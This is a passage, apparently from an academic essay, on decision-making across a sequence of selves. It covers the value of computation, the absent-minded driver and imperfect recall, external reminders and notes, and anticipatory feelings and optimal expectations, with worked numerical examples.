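VOC(c) = E[ max over a of U(a | result of c) ]  -  max over a of U(a)  -  cost(c)
```

The first term is the expected value of the best act once the result is known, and the second is the value of the act that looks best now. Without the cost, VOC could never be negative, for the same reason that free information never lowers expected value in Good's theorem. The agent should stop thinking when no further computation is worth its cost.

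*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives a small numerical example. A person can go to a party, see a film or stay at home. The party is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, the film 1.75 or 0.25, and home is worth 0. She can find out what the party or the film would be worth by thinking hard enough about it, but doing so reduces her payoff by 0.2.

If she doesn't think first, she should see the film, which is worth 1 on average. If she thinks about the party first, half the time she will learn that it is worth 1.5 and go. Otherwise she will see the film. This gives her 1.25 on average, before subtracting 0.2 for the thinking, so thinking about the party is worth 1.25 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.05. Thinking only about the film is worth −0.2, because she would see it whatever she learned.

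But if staying at home is worth 0.9 instead, she should think about the film first. She could then stay at home if the film turned out bad, so the thought is worth 0.125. So no fixed ranking of thoughts works in both cases.

Considering one thought at a time can also lead an agent to stop too early. In the original case, thinking about the film and then, if the news is bad, about the party is worth 0.0125, even though the first thought has negative value by itself. Hay and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy thinks whenever it would under the one-step rule, and may also think at other times. They also prove that the expected number of thoughts is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of a thought, which here is 0.3125/0.2, or about 1.6.

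The one-step rule can still be useful, even though Russell and Wefald (1989) concede in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that its assumption is untenable in general. Their Othello program, which used this approach, soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

Calculating the value of a thought also takes thought, so the formula does not end the regress by itself. But an agent doesn't have to derive its rule for thinking each time. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats reasoning as a sequence of choices in which each computation changes the agent's beliefs, so the agent can learn a policy for choosing computations. An earlier self, a teacher or a designer can then do the work of finding a good rule, and later selves can follow it.

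### Which decisions to think through now

Much of what a self could think about concerns choices that a later self will face. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's *Thinking ahead* (2009) studies when an agent should settle such choices in advance. In the 2005 working version, an investor pays a set-up cost to start a project. One period later, one of two situations arises, and the investor must choose between a safe act and a risky one. Thinking about a situation can reveal whether the risky act would succeed in it. Each attempt to work this out either produces the answer at once or uses up a period.

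The project is worth starting whatever the investor learns, so thinking ahead cannot improve the decision to start. Thinking ahead lets the investor act sooner once a situation arises, but it may delay the start.

Suppose the situations are equally likely. The safe act brings 10, while the risky act brings 16 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. Each attempt at thinking succeeds with probability 0.5, and δ is 0.9. The table gives the expected value of three ways to proceed.

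| Set-up cost | Start now, think when a situation arises | Think about one situation first, and about the other only if the news is bad | Think about both first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | **8.62** | 8.33 | 8.08 |
| 6.5 | 5.12 | **5.23** | 5.19 |
| 8 | 3.62 | 3.90 | **3.95** |

With a low set-up cost, the project is very profitable, so the investor shouldn't delay it. With a high one, waiting sacrifices less profit, and it avoids paying for a project that brings no return until the investor has done more thinking. In the middle row, the investor should start as soon as the first situation turns out well. Economists call this *satisficing*, or settling for something good enough. Here the standard for "good enough" follows from the cost of delay, so it isn't arbitrary.

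Bolton and Faure-Grimaud find that an investor who thinks ahead should begin with the situations that are more likely, easier to work out, more valuable or more urgent. If there are too many situations, it is best not to think ahead at all, because a later self will know which one has arisen and will have to think about only that one. With a set-up cost of 8, nine equally likely situations are enough to make starting at once the best choice.

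They respond to the regress by suggesting that an agent overwhelmed by planning should act on a best guess and think later. This answer is incomplete because the investor in their model works out perfectly which thoughts to postpone. But a person can follow the advice without repeating that calculation.

### What people think about first

In *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2023) report a series of experiments suggesting that people choose their thoughts in a similar way. Participants saw an incomplete block puzzle and six loose pieces. Larger pieces were worth more points, but a piece that didn't fit was worth nothing. Participants had to rotate a piece mentally to find out whether it fitted, and they had five seconds to study all six.

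The researchers recruited 150 people for the first experiment. Those included in the analysis reported considering 2.66 pieces on average, and they favoured the large ones. Since people may misremember what they thought about, the next experiment measured reaction times. After the five seconds, 60 participants had to pick the better of the two large pieces or the better of the two small ones. Those who answered correctly took 2.56 seconds on average for the large pieces and 5.20 for the small ones, which suggests that they had already examined the large ones.

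The result did not depend on size itself. People were faster with the small pieces when those were more valuable, and slower with the large ones when the final choice was between two pieces they had not seen before.

Ongchoco and colleagues then used a computer model to look for problems in which it is better to start with the unpromising options. One such problem had two large pieces and four small ones, and anyone who chose one of the small pieces, the "snake", would lose 10 points. If the final choice is between only two of the six pieces, a person may have no good option and will need to know which one to avoid.

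Some participants unknowingly got a puzzle in which every small piece was a snake, so anyone looking for a snake would find one at once and could move on. Others got a puzzle with no snake. When 70 people then had to choose between the two large pieces, those with the easy search took 2.11 seconds and those with the impossible one took 2.89. The second group had apparently spent more time on the small pieces.

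These experiments bear on the regress. Participants could see how large a piece was before they rotated it, and that helped them decide which pieces to rotate. A cue that takes little effort to notice can therefore guide effortful thinking without requiring more of it. But the researchers supplied all six options and explained how size related to value. In ordinary life a person often has to come up with the options herself and may have no reliable cue.

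### Plans that can always be extended

Pollock also argues that, for most plans, "best" has no clear meaning. He imagines an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is worth 5, and delivering it to the second is worth 4. The robot could also recharge its battery afterwards, which is worth 3. Delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 7, more than only delivering to the first. But delivering to the first office and then recharging is worth 8, and adding another errand to the second plan could make it worth more than that. If a plan is rational only when no other plan is better, the robot can never rationally adopt one.

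A plan for the agent's whole life would leave nothing to add, but Pollock thinks such plans are far too large to construct. He suggests that the agent combine the plans it has already adopted into a *master plan* and judge a new plan by its effect on the master plan's value. Thirty plans of ten steps each would give a master plan of only 300 steps.

One reply is that the robot should compare its options over the same period. A later self can recharge the battery whichever office the robot chooses, so the comparison is between 8 and 7, and the first office is better. Backward induction compares options this way because it values each act together with what later selves will do. If the choice of office affects the robot's chance of reaching a charger, the robot needs to take that into account, but it doesn't have to add unrelated errands to only one option.

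The objection also has a mathematical reply for agents that never stop acting. Tětek and colleagues note that a best policy always exists in their model, where each period's utility is bounded and the agent discounts the future exponentially. Adding more errands therefore cannot raise the total without limit. Pollock's practical point still stands, because knowing that a best policy exists doesn't help an agent find it.

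### Which errors grow

An agent that cannot find the best policy may still come close. Everitt and colleagues showed that self-modification does not harm a perfect optimiser that evaluates the future realistically. Tětek and colleagues studied slightly imperfect agents and measured how much value such an agent might lose from step *t* onwards, without discounting the loss back to the start. In the table, γ is the agent's discount factor, and each period's utility is between 0 and 1.

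| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's initial choice is worth up to ε less than the best | ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it rises from 0.1 at step 1 to 10 at step 45 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, 0.2 |
| Its probabilities are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, 1.65 |
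| It uses γ when the right discount factor is a higher number, γ* | about (2γ*<sup>*k*</sup> − 1)/(1 − γ*), where *k* = −1/log<sub>2</sub> γ | With γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.99, 87 |

Only the first kind of loss can grow over time. Suppose the agent installs a successor that works perfectly for 44 steps and then earns nothing. With γ at 0.9, the loss measured from step 45 is 10, the maximum possible. Measured from the start, it is 10 × 0.9<sup>44</sup>, or just under 0.1, so an agent that overlooks differences of 0.1 might choose this successor.

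An agent that optimises perfectly but has the wrong goal, beliefs or discount factor will not do this, because it keeps choosing what is best by its own standards. Its losses can still be large. In the last row, the agent could lose 87 of a possible 100 through impatience alone, whether or not it can modify itself.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, and that nobody else can correct it.

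### What a limited self needs

The objection rules out a self that surveys every plan, foresees everything its successor will do and always has the most useful thought. But a self doesn't need these abilities to choose with its successors in mind. For example, a person can put her alarm clock across the room based on a rough guess about how she will act in the morning.

Allowing for limits does make the model harder to test. Lipman holds that agents always choose what looks best to them, so to predict an agent's choice we have to know how the options look to her. If we can attribute any perception we like to her, we can explain anything she does. Experiments like the one with the puzzle pieces reduce this freedom by separately checking what people have considered.

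Some of the earlier results also hold in a weaker form. Under the one-shot deviation principle, if selves have the same goal and full memory, a pattern that no single self can improve on is the best one. Suppose instead that each self overlooks improvements worth up to ε, and let *G* be the pattern's total shortfall from the best. The third step of the proof then shows that *G* is at most δ*G* + ε, and therefore at most ε/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the agent falls short by at most 1, however long it continues.

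Tětek and colleagues limit only the first self's error, so their agent can lose ten times as much. The smaller bound requires every later self to be as careful as the first. That assumption is reasonable for a person whose judgment changes little from day to day, but a program that rewrites how it reasons may produce a successor that no longer detects its mistakes.

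## Forgetting and external memory

A successor can share its predecessor's goals and reason just as carefully, yet do badly because it has forgotten something. This is why the one-shot deviation principle requires full memory. The forgetful agent in the left-right game knew that it was making its second choice, but some agents cannot tell whether they have already chosen.

### The absent-minded driver

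In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, and if he misses both he will have to sleep at a motel. He knows that the exits look alike and that at either one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

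```
First junction
 |-- exit ------------------------------- 0  (disastrous area)
 |-- continue -- Second junction
                  |-- exit -------------- 4  (home)
                  |-- continue ---------- 1  (motel)
```

He can't plan to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, because he won't know which is which. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*<sup>2</sup>. His expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>2</sup>, or 4*p* − 3*p*<sup>2</sup>. This is greatest when 4 − 6*p* = 0, so he should continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

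An agent that can always tell whether it has been at a decision point before never needs to randomise, because some definite plan is at least as good as any random one. John Isbell showed this in 1957.

### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose the driver adopts this plan and comes to a junction. Over many trips, he would reach the second junction twice for every three times he reached the first, so he assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first.

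He now reconsiders *p* for the rest of the trip. If he is at the first junction, a new *p* is worth 4*p* − 3*p*<sup>2</sup>. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*<sup>2</sup>, which is greatest when *p* is 1/3. Switching to 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8, and keeping 2/3 only 1.6.

Unlike Strotz's spendthrift, the driver wants the same things as before. He already knew in the bar that he would come to a junction, so he has learned nothing new, unlike Alice.

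The driver would want to revise a *p* of 1/3 too. If he continues a third of the time, the junction he is at is the first in three cases out of four, and with that estimate he would prefer a *p* of 1/2. The only value he would not want to revise is 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could have had.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply that there is no paradox. At a junction, the driver decides only what to do there. He will reason the same way at the other junction, but he can't make that choice from where he is. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) applies their reasoning to negotiators who lose track of the round, and adds that such an agent will forget departing from its plan.

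So the driver should assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting now is worth 4 if he is at the second junction and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 at the second junction and 2 at the first, where it gives him a one-third chance of 4 and a two-thirds chance of 1. Its expected value is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to change his plan.

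The calculation that favoured 1/3 applied the new probability to both junctions but kept the 0.4 chance of being at the second, which depends on the old probability. Piccione and Rubinstein make the related point that standard decision theory treats the state of the world as independent of the act, but whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what he did at the first, where he followed the same rule.

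In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept that the inconsistency disappears if the driver controls only his present act. They had described this solution themselves, but they do not think it is the only reasonable one. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince him that his choice is a one-off when he may soon face an identical one.

Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two agents, either of whom may drive first. That game has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. They get 4 if the agent who continues drives first and 0 otherwise. Each order is equally likely, so the average payoff is 2. The driver cannot use this solution, because he would need some sign of which agent he was.

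A change of behaviour on the road is not always a mistake. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, describes a traveller who can buy lottery tickets at $30 each, with a prize of $100. At the start, the chance of winning is one in four, so a ticket loses $5 on average. Half of all trips go on to a second point, where the chance is one in two and a ticket gains $20 on average. A traveller who knows he is at the start should refuse, but one who can't tell the two points apart should buy every time a ticket is offered, because he gains −5 + ½ × 20 = $5 per trip on average.

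### Causal and evidential selves

Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver is a causal self, because he assumes that his current act does not change what he does elsewhere. An evidential self treats its act as evidence that it does the same at every point it cannot distinguish from this one, including any it has already passed. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) pairs each kind of self with its own way of estimating where it is.

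The Sleeping Beauty problem shows why the pairing matters. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. "Thirders" count awakenings and say that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, while "halfers" count coin tosses and say 1/2. If she is offered a bet at each awakening that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails, taking it every time loses an average of 45 cents per coin toss, because she bets twice when the coin lands tails.

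A causal thirder expects to lose 30 cents on each bet and refuses. An evidential halfer also refuses, because she reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at every awakening, and so she expects to lose 45 cents. But a causal halfer expects to gain 5 cents on each bet and accepts every time. Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet of this form to argue against halfer beliefs. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that evidential halfers and causal thirders generally reach the same decisions, so we can't infer someone's beliefs or decision theory from her choices alone.

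The table applies these ideas to the driver. A chance of continuing is stable if a driver who uses it, both to act and to estimate his position, has no reason to change it.

| What the driver thinks he controls | How he estimates his position | Stable chance of continuing | Value in the bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This junction only (causal) | by how often he would be at each junction | 2/3 | 1.33 |
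| This junction only (causal) | by dividing the probability of each trip equally among its junctions | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| This junction and any later one | by how often he would be at each junction | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Every junction, including any he has passed (evidential) | by the probability of each whole trip | 2/3 | 1.33 |

The first and last rows are the pairings that Tewolde and colleagues study. Both recover the plan the driver made in the bar, though they do not always agree. Their 2024 example is a highway with three junctions, where exiting at the third is worth 6 and every other outcome is worth 0. For a causal self, always exiting is stable, because continuing just this once would only bring the driver to the second junction, where he would exit and get 0. An evidential self sees that tossing a coin at every junction would be worth 6 × 1/8 = 0.75, so it gives up always exiting.

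### Why forgetful agents are hard to plan for

If an agent remembers everything, a computer can find its best plan in time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the decision tree. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that forgetting makes the problem NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also quickly solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even if the agent cannot tell any of its decision points apart and acts at most twice.

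One of their proofs uses a logic puzzle about a formula made of many clauses. Each clause mentions three variables and holds if at least one of them has the right truth value. Chance picks a clause, and the agent has to call each of its variables true or false, one at a time, without knowing which clause was picked. The agent earns 1 if the clause holds. It can be sure of earning 1 only if a single set of answers makes every clause hold, so finding the best plan is as hard as solving the puzzle. An agent that knew the clause could choose answers that make it hold.

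Since the best plan may be too hard to find, we might settle for a stable plan, which no self would change on its own. A computer can quickly find one for causal selves if small errors are acceptable, but there is probably no fast general method for evidential selves. To check a plan, a causal self only has to compare definite acts, while an evidential self also has to compare every way of randomising among them. On the three-junction highway, for example, always continuing is no better than always exiting, and the driver can do better only by mixing the two.

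Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this is a reason to prefer the causal approach for some purposes. It is a weak reason if we find a poor plan, such as exiting every time for a payoff of 0.

When an agent plays against someone else, forgetting can also leave the game without a Nash equilibrium. In the 2024 paper's example, a football player taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. If she always shoots to the same side, the goalkeeper will jump that way. If she randomises, she will often fail to match her earlier choice, and would do better to pick a side. However, an equilibrium among causal selves always exists.

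### What memory is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much an agent would gain from remembering everything it once knew, as the ratio of its payoff with perfect recall to its payoff without it. For the absent-minded driver the ratio is 3, because perfect recall would raise his payoff from 4/3 to 4.

The ratio can be much larger. In one of their examples, Lenny chooses left or right in each of *n* rounds, and his memory resets after every round. He earns 1 if he goes left for the first half of the rounds and right for the second half, and nothing otherwise. With perfect recall he always succeeds. Without it, his best strategy is to toss a coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. Over ten rounds, memory makes his expected payoff 1,024 times as large.

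Chance events can also make memory valuable. Dory sees which of *n* options chance has picked and has to name it twice, but forgets it after the first time. She can only guess the second time, so memory would multiply her chance of success by *n*.

If chance plays no part and the agent can always tell its decision points apart, the ratio is 1. The agent can then adopt a definite plan and does not need to remember having carried out each step. This assumes that the agent still knows the plan and that all its selves follow it, which the separate selves in the left-right game may not do.

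Berker and colleagues also show that memory can hurt an agent by making others trust it less. Alice is considering letting an investment program called Bobble manage her money after a free trial. Suppose Bobble gets 0 if it cheats during the trial, because Alice catches it, 4 if it cheats once it has her money, and 3 if it never cheats. This is the driver's problem with 3 in place of 1. If Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over and cheats with probability *d* each time, its expected payoff is (1 − *d*)(3 + *d*), which is greatest when *d* is 0, so Alice can trust it. If Bobble remembers the trial, it will behave well until it has the money and then cheat. Alice foresees this and turns Bobble down, which leaves both worse off than if she could trust it.

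Such cases are of interest partly because designers can decide what a program forgets. Tewolde and colleagues also point to copies of one program that may act without sharing what they know, and to programs tested in simulation that may not know later what they did there.

Most agents cannot remember everything, so they have to choose what to keep. Berker and colleagues prove that choosing which memories to add within a limit is NP-hard even for a single agent. Sometimes an agent needs to keep only a conclusion. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an officer who can see a battlefield and cannot explain the enemy's position to the artillery, but can tell them whether to fire. Jehiel and Steiner (2019) found in *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints* that selective memory also helps an agent that retains only its latest observation.

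### A mark at the first junction

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver cannot use an external device to keep track of where he is. Most people with his problem would use one, which suggests an objection to the whole idea of choosing thoughts for the sake of one's successors. A note can carry a plan or a fact to the next self, so the present self does not need to hold the thought.

We can test the objection by giving the driver a card, which he turns over on his dashboard as he passes the first junction. Suppose this fails with probability *e*, because he forgets to turn the card or it falls on the floor. If he sees the turned card, he must be at the second junction, so he exits and gets 4. If he doesn't see it, he may be at either junction, and he continues with probability *p*.

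1. He gets past the first junction with probability *p*, since there is never a mark there.
2. At the second junction, the mark is present with probability 1 − *e*, and he gets 4.
3. With probability *e* the mark is missing. He then exits with probability 1 − *p* and continues with probability *p*, which is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*.
4. Altogether, the plan is worth *p*[4(1 − *e*) + *e*(4 − 3*p*)], which simplifies to 4*p* − 3*ep*<sup>2</sup>.

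The value rises with *p* as long as 4 − 6*ep* is positive, which holds until *p* reaches 2/(3*e*). If *e* is 2/3 or less, that point is at or beyond 1, so the driver should always continue when he sees no mark, which is worth 4 − 3*e*. If *e* is above 2/3, he should continue with probability 2/(3*e*), which is worth 8/(3*e*) − 4/(3*e*) = 4/(3*e*).

| Chance that the mark fails | Best chance of continuing without a mark | Value |
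| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Even a mark that fails half the time nearly doubles the driver's expected payoff. It also removes the need to randomise, because a driver who trusts the mark enough can follow a definite rule.

With a mark, the driver gains less from trying to remember that he has passed the first junction. Suppose that by concentrating, he could remember this four times out of five. Without a mark, concentrating raises his expected payoff from 1.33 to 3.4, a gain of 2.07. With a mark that fails one time in ten, concentrating helps only when the mark fails. If his memory and the mark fail independently, both fail 2% of the time, so concentrating raises his expected payoff from 3.7 to 3.94, a gain of only 0.24. If the effort of concentrating for the whole drive is as bad for him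 as losing 0.5 in payoff, he should concentrate only if he has no mark.

The objection therefore holds for many thoughts that only carry information. But turning the card is also an act that shapes what the next self will know, so the objection does not show that the model is wrong.

### How people use reminders

The psychologist Sam Gilbert has studied when people choose to rely on reminders. In an online task he introduced in 2015, participants dragged numbered circles in sequence to the bottom of a box, but had to remember to drag a few to other edges. They could set a reminder by moving those circles next to their target edge at the start. In four experiments with 1,196 people, reminders improved performance. People set more reminders when they had more to remember or when an interruption was likely, as they should if they foresee what their next self will forget.

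Their forecasts are sometimes inaccurate. In another Gilbert study from the same year, with 400 participants, people who were less confident in their memory set more reminders, regardless of their actual ability.

In 2020, Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people use reminders too much. Participants could earn 10 points for each item they remembered unaided, or fewer points per item with reminders. Someone who would remember 60% of the items unaided and 95% with reminders would average about 6 points per item either way if each item remembered with reminders earned 6.3 points. On average, people chose reminders even when they would have earned more without them, partly because they underestimated their memory. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them which option was likely to earn more. Effort also mattered, since Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert found that the bias shrank, but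 did not vanish, when pay depended on performance.

Over longer periods, people can overestimate their memory. The economist Keith Ericson offered students a choice between a smaller automatic payment and a larger one that they would have to remember to claim about six months later. Their choices implied that they expected to claim the larger payment 76% of the time, but only 53% did. Ericson's students had to imagine themselves months later, with other things on their minds, whereas Gilbert's participants were judging their memory over a short task they had just practised.

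### Finding, understanding and trusting a note

A note influences a later self only if that self comes across it at the right time. Todd Rogers and Katherine Milkman asked people to pick up a paper clip as they left a study so that a charity would receive a donation. Of those told that an unusual object would be there to remind them, 74% remembered, compared with 42% of the others. The object carried no message and worked because people had already linked it to what they meant to do, so the external cue still depended on their memory.

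The driver's card works only if he knows at both junctions that a turned card means "exit here". Armstrong points out that a commitment can't bind a later self who doesn't remember making it. Likewise, the card is no use if the driver has forgotten what it means. He could write the instruction on the card, but he would still have to recognise the handwriting as his own and know which journey it was for. A second note explaining the first would have the same problem, so at some point the later self has to rely on something it already knows.

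A successor also has to decide whether to believe the note. Suppose the driver forgets to reset his card after one trip in ten, so that it is already turned at the first junction of the next trip and he exits too early. His expected payoff, which was 3.7 with a 10% chance of failure at the second junction, falls to 0.9 × 3.7, or 3.33. Other people can also alter a note. In 2019, Evan Risko and colleagues let participants save lists of words in a file, then secretly added a word, and few participants noticed.

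An earlier self may have its own reasons to mislead a later one. Suppose that Carrillo and Mariotti's indulgence, which gives a pleasure of 1, causes a harm of 1.5 with probability three quarters and a harm of 3 otherwise, and that today's self finds out which it is and leaves a note. Today's self wants tomorrow's to abstain in either case, so it would write "3" whatever it had found. Tomorrow's self can work this out, so it ignores the note. It expects a harm of 1.875, which present bias halves to about 0.94, less than the pleasure, so it indulges. It does this even when the harm is 3 and both selves would prefer to abstain, because it can't tell an honest note from a dishonest one.

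If the possible harms were 0.5 and 4, the two selves would agree, so tomorrow's self could believe the note. Today's self could also leave evidence that it cannot fake, such as a doctor's letter. Tomorrow's self would then abstain if the letter put the harm at 3, but would take the absence of a letter as a sign that the harm was only 1.5. Relying on memory instead of a note does not entirely avoid this problem, because Bénabou and Tirole's agents distrust their own memories for much the same reason.

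### Is a notebook part of the mind?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some of a person's notes are among their beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

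Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because it is always with him, he can consult it easily, he automatically trusts what he reads in it, and he wrote each entry because he accepted it at the time. They do not claim this for every note. Their conditions closely match the ways a note can fail. A card that the absent-minded driver always checks and never doubts comes close to meeting them, but a scrap of paper that he might not notice does not.

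If Clark and Chalmers are right, the external-memory objection is much weaker, because writing in the notebook is one way of holding a thought. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. In the model, the value of a thought or a note depends on how likely it is to change the next self's act, so the modeller can count the notebook as part of the agent's mental state or as part of its surroundings without settling the dispute.

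Still, a thought that someone keeps in mind can affect every self along the way, while a note in a closed drawer affects none of them until one opens the drawer and reads it. The woman with the alarm clock pictured her feet landing on the floor to make herself more likely to get up. A card by the bed with "get up at six" written on it would preserve her plan, but she already remembers it, and the card might not make her any more likely to follow it.

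A person may want to pass on a plan to a later self without having to keep thinking about it. In 2018, Michael Scullin and colleagues asked 57 young adults to spend five minutes writing before bed in a sleep laboratory. Those who listed tasks they still had to do fell asleep about nine minutes sooner, on average, than those who wrote about tasks they had finished.

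## Preferences over thoughts

Someone who lists tomorrow's tasks before bed may want relief from thinking about them as much as she wants a record. In the models so far, a thought has value only for what it leads a later self to do, so that relief is left out.

A modest correction is to add *belief-based utility*, the value or disvalue of having a belief or thought, apart from what it leads one to do. Payoffs then depend on states of mind as well as on outcomes. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains make choices and the safety of brain-like AI, makes the much stronger claim that all of a person's preferences are over thoughts, and that an outcome matters to her only as she thinks of it. One can accept the modest correction without accepting his claim. For example, a woman can hate waiting for test results and still rank the possible results the same way however she thinks of them.

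### Feelings about the future

In *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, the economists Caplin and Leahy (2001) extended expected utility theory to feelings people have while waiting to learn an outcome, such as anxiety or hope. They showed that these feelings can make a person's plans inconsistent over time.

Suppose an investor will learn in a year how her fund has done. The risky fund is worth 2 units more than the safe one on average, but a year of expecting to hold it brings 3 units of anxiety. She can switch funds until the last day. At the start she prefers the safe fund. By the last day she can't undo the year's anxiety, so only the extra 2 units matter to her last self, and she switches to the risky fund even though she has no present bias. If she foresees the switch, she is anxious all year and ends up 1 unit worse off than if she had locked her money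 into the safe fund.

Anticipation also breaks Good's theorem that free information never hurts, because a belief now has a value of its own besides its use in choosing. In Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, a patient may develop an incurable disease in ten years. Let *p* be her probability of staying healthy. If she will in fact stay healthy, her utility is α*p* + (1 − α). If she will fall ill, it is β*p*. So α measures how much hope matters to someone who turns out to be well, and β how much it matters to someone who turns out to be ill. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the value of holding belief *p*:

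```
K(p) = (α − β)p² + (1 − α + β)p
```

A test that is equally likely to raise or lower *p* by δ changes the average value of K by (α − β)δ<sup>2</sup>. She therefore wants as much information as possible if α is larger than β, and none if β is larger. With α at 0.2, β at 0.6 and *p* at one half, not knowing is worth 0.6, while a perfect test leaves her with 1 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.5. The test takes hope away from people who will fall ill and gives it to people who will be well, and in this example the first group benefits more from hope.

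Fear can also determine whether a person acts on a warning. Caplin builds on Kim Witte's work on health messages. Suppose fear equals the remaining risk multiplied by the attention a person gives it, and taking a precaution increases that attention by half. A precaution that cuts a 10% risk to 2% reduces her fear from 10 to 3, but one that cuts it only to 8% raises her fear to 12. A more alarming message that doubled her attention, whether or not she took the precaution, would double that increase from 2 to 4 and make her even less willing to take the weak precaution.

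### Optimal expectations

If hope feels good, an accurate belief may not be the one that makes a life go best. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, look for the beliefs that maximise a person's average happiness over all periods, calculated with the true probabilities. Her happiness at any time includes the utility she then expects in the future. An optimist enjoys the wait more but gets worse results because she acts on her optimism.

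A woman waiting to hear about a job has to decide how much to prepare for a rejection. The right amount depends on her true chance of getting the job, and if she prepares for the wrong chance, she loses the square of the error. If she overestimates her chance by *x*, she gains 0.2*x* in comfort while she waits and loses *x*<sup>2</sup> through worse preparation. Her net gain, 0.2*x* − *x*<sup>2</sup>, is greatest when 0.2 − 2*x* = 0, so the best *x* is 0.1. She then gains 0.02 in comfort and loses 0.01, for a net gain of 0.01. Her net gain falls to zero when *x* is 0.2.

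A little optimism makes her better off because she starts from the best preparation, and a small departure from it does very little harm. The first 0.01 of optimism adds 0.002 in comfort and does only 0.0001 in harm. If mistakes are ten times as harmful, the best *x* falls to 0.01.

The waiting self gets the comfort and a later self bears the loss, so it matters who sets *x*. A waiting self with β at 1/2 would count the loss at half its size and choose 0.2, which cancels the whole gain. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid this conflict by treating the bias as the product of an unconscious process that the agent doesn't know about, so none of its selves chooses it. Carrillo and Mariotti's agent used ignorance to steer its later choices, but in Brunnermeier and Parker's model any effect of the bias on what the agent does counts purely as a loss.

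The theory predicts that investors will overestimate the returns on what they hold and will sometimes buy assets that lose money on average but offer a small chance of a very large gain, like lottery tickets. An agent can overestimate the chances only of outcomes that are possible, so she may believe her ticket will win, but not that she will win without one. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people begin a task hopefully and examine their hopes more carefully when a mistake would be serious. They note that weather forecasters and people who publish betting odds make very accurate predictions.

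### Avoiding and seeking news

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited disorder, and a blood test can show with certainty whether a person will develop it. In studies, 5 to 10% of people at high risk take the test. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease. People with a confirmed diagnosis decided differently, so the result would have been useful. The test also costs little, so many people probably avoid it because they do not want to live with bad news.

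Brain damage may explain some of the optimism, however. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (Klinowski and Paulsen, 2013) points out that the disease damages brain regions people need to recognise their own impairments. Patients underestimate their own difficulties but can judge the same difficulties accurately in others. In one study that followed carriers of the gene for years, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. The optimism of someone like this may not be a comforting belief that she could have corrected.

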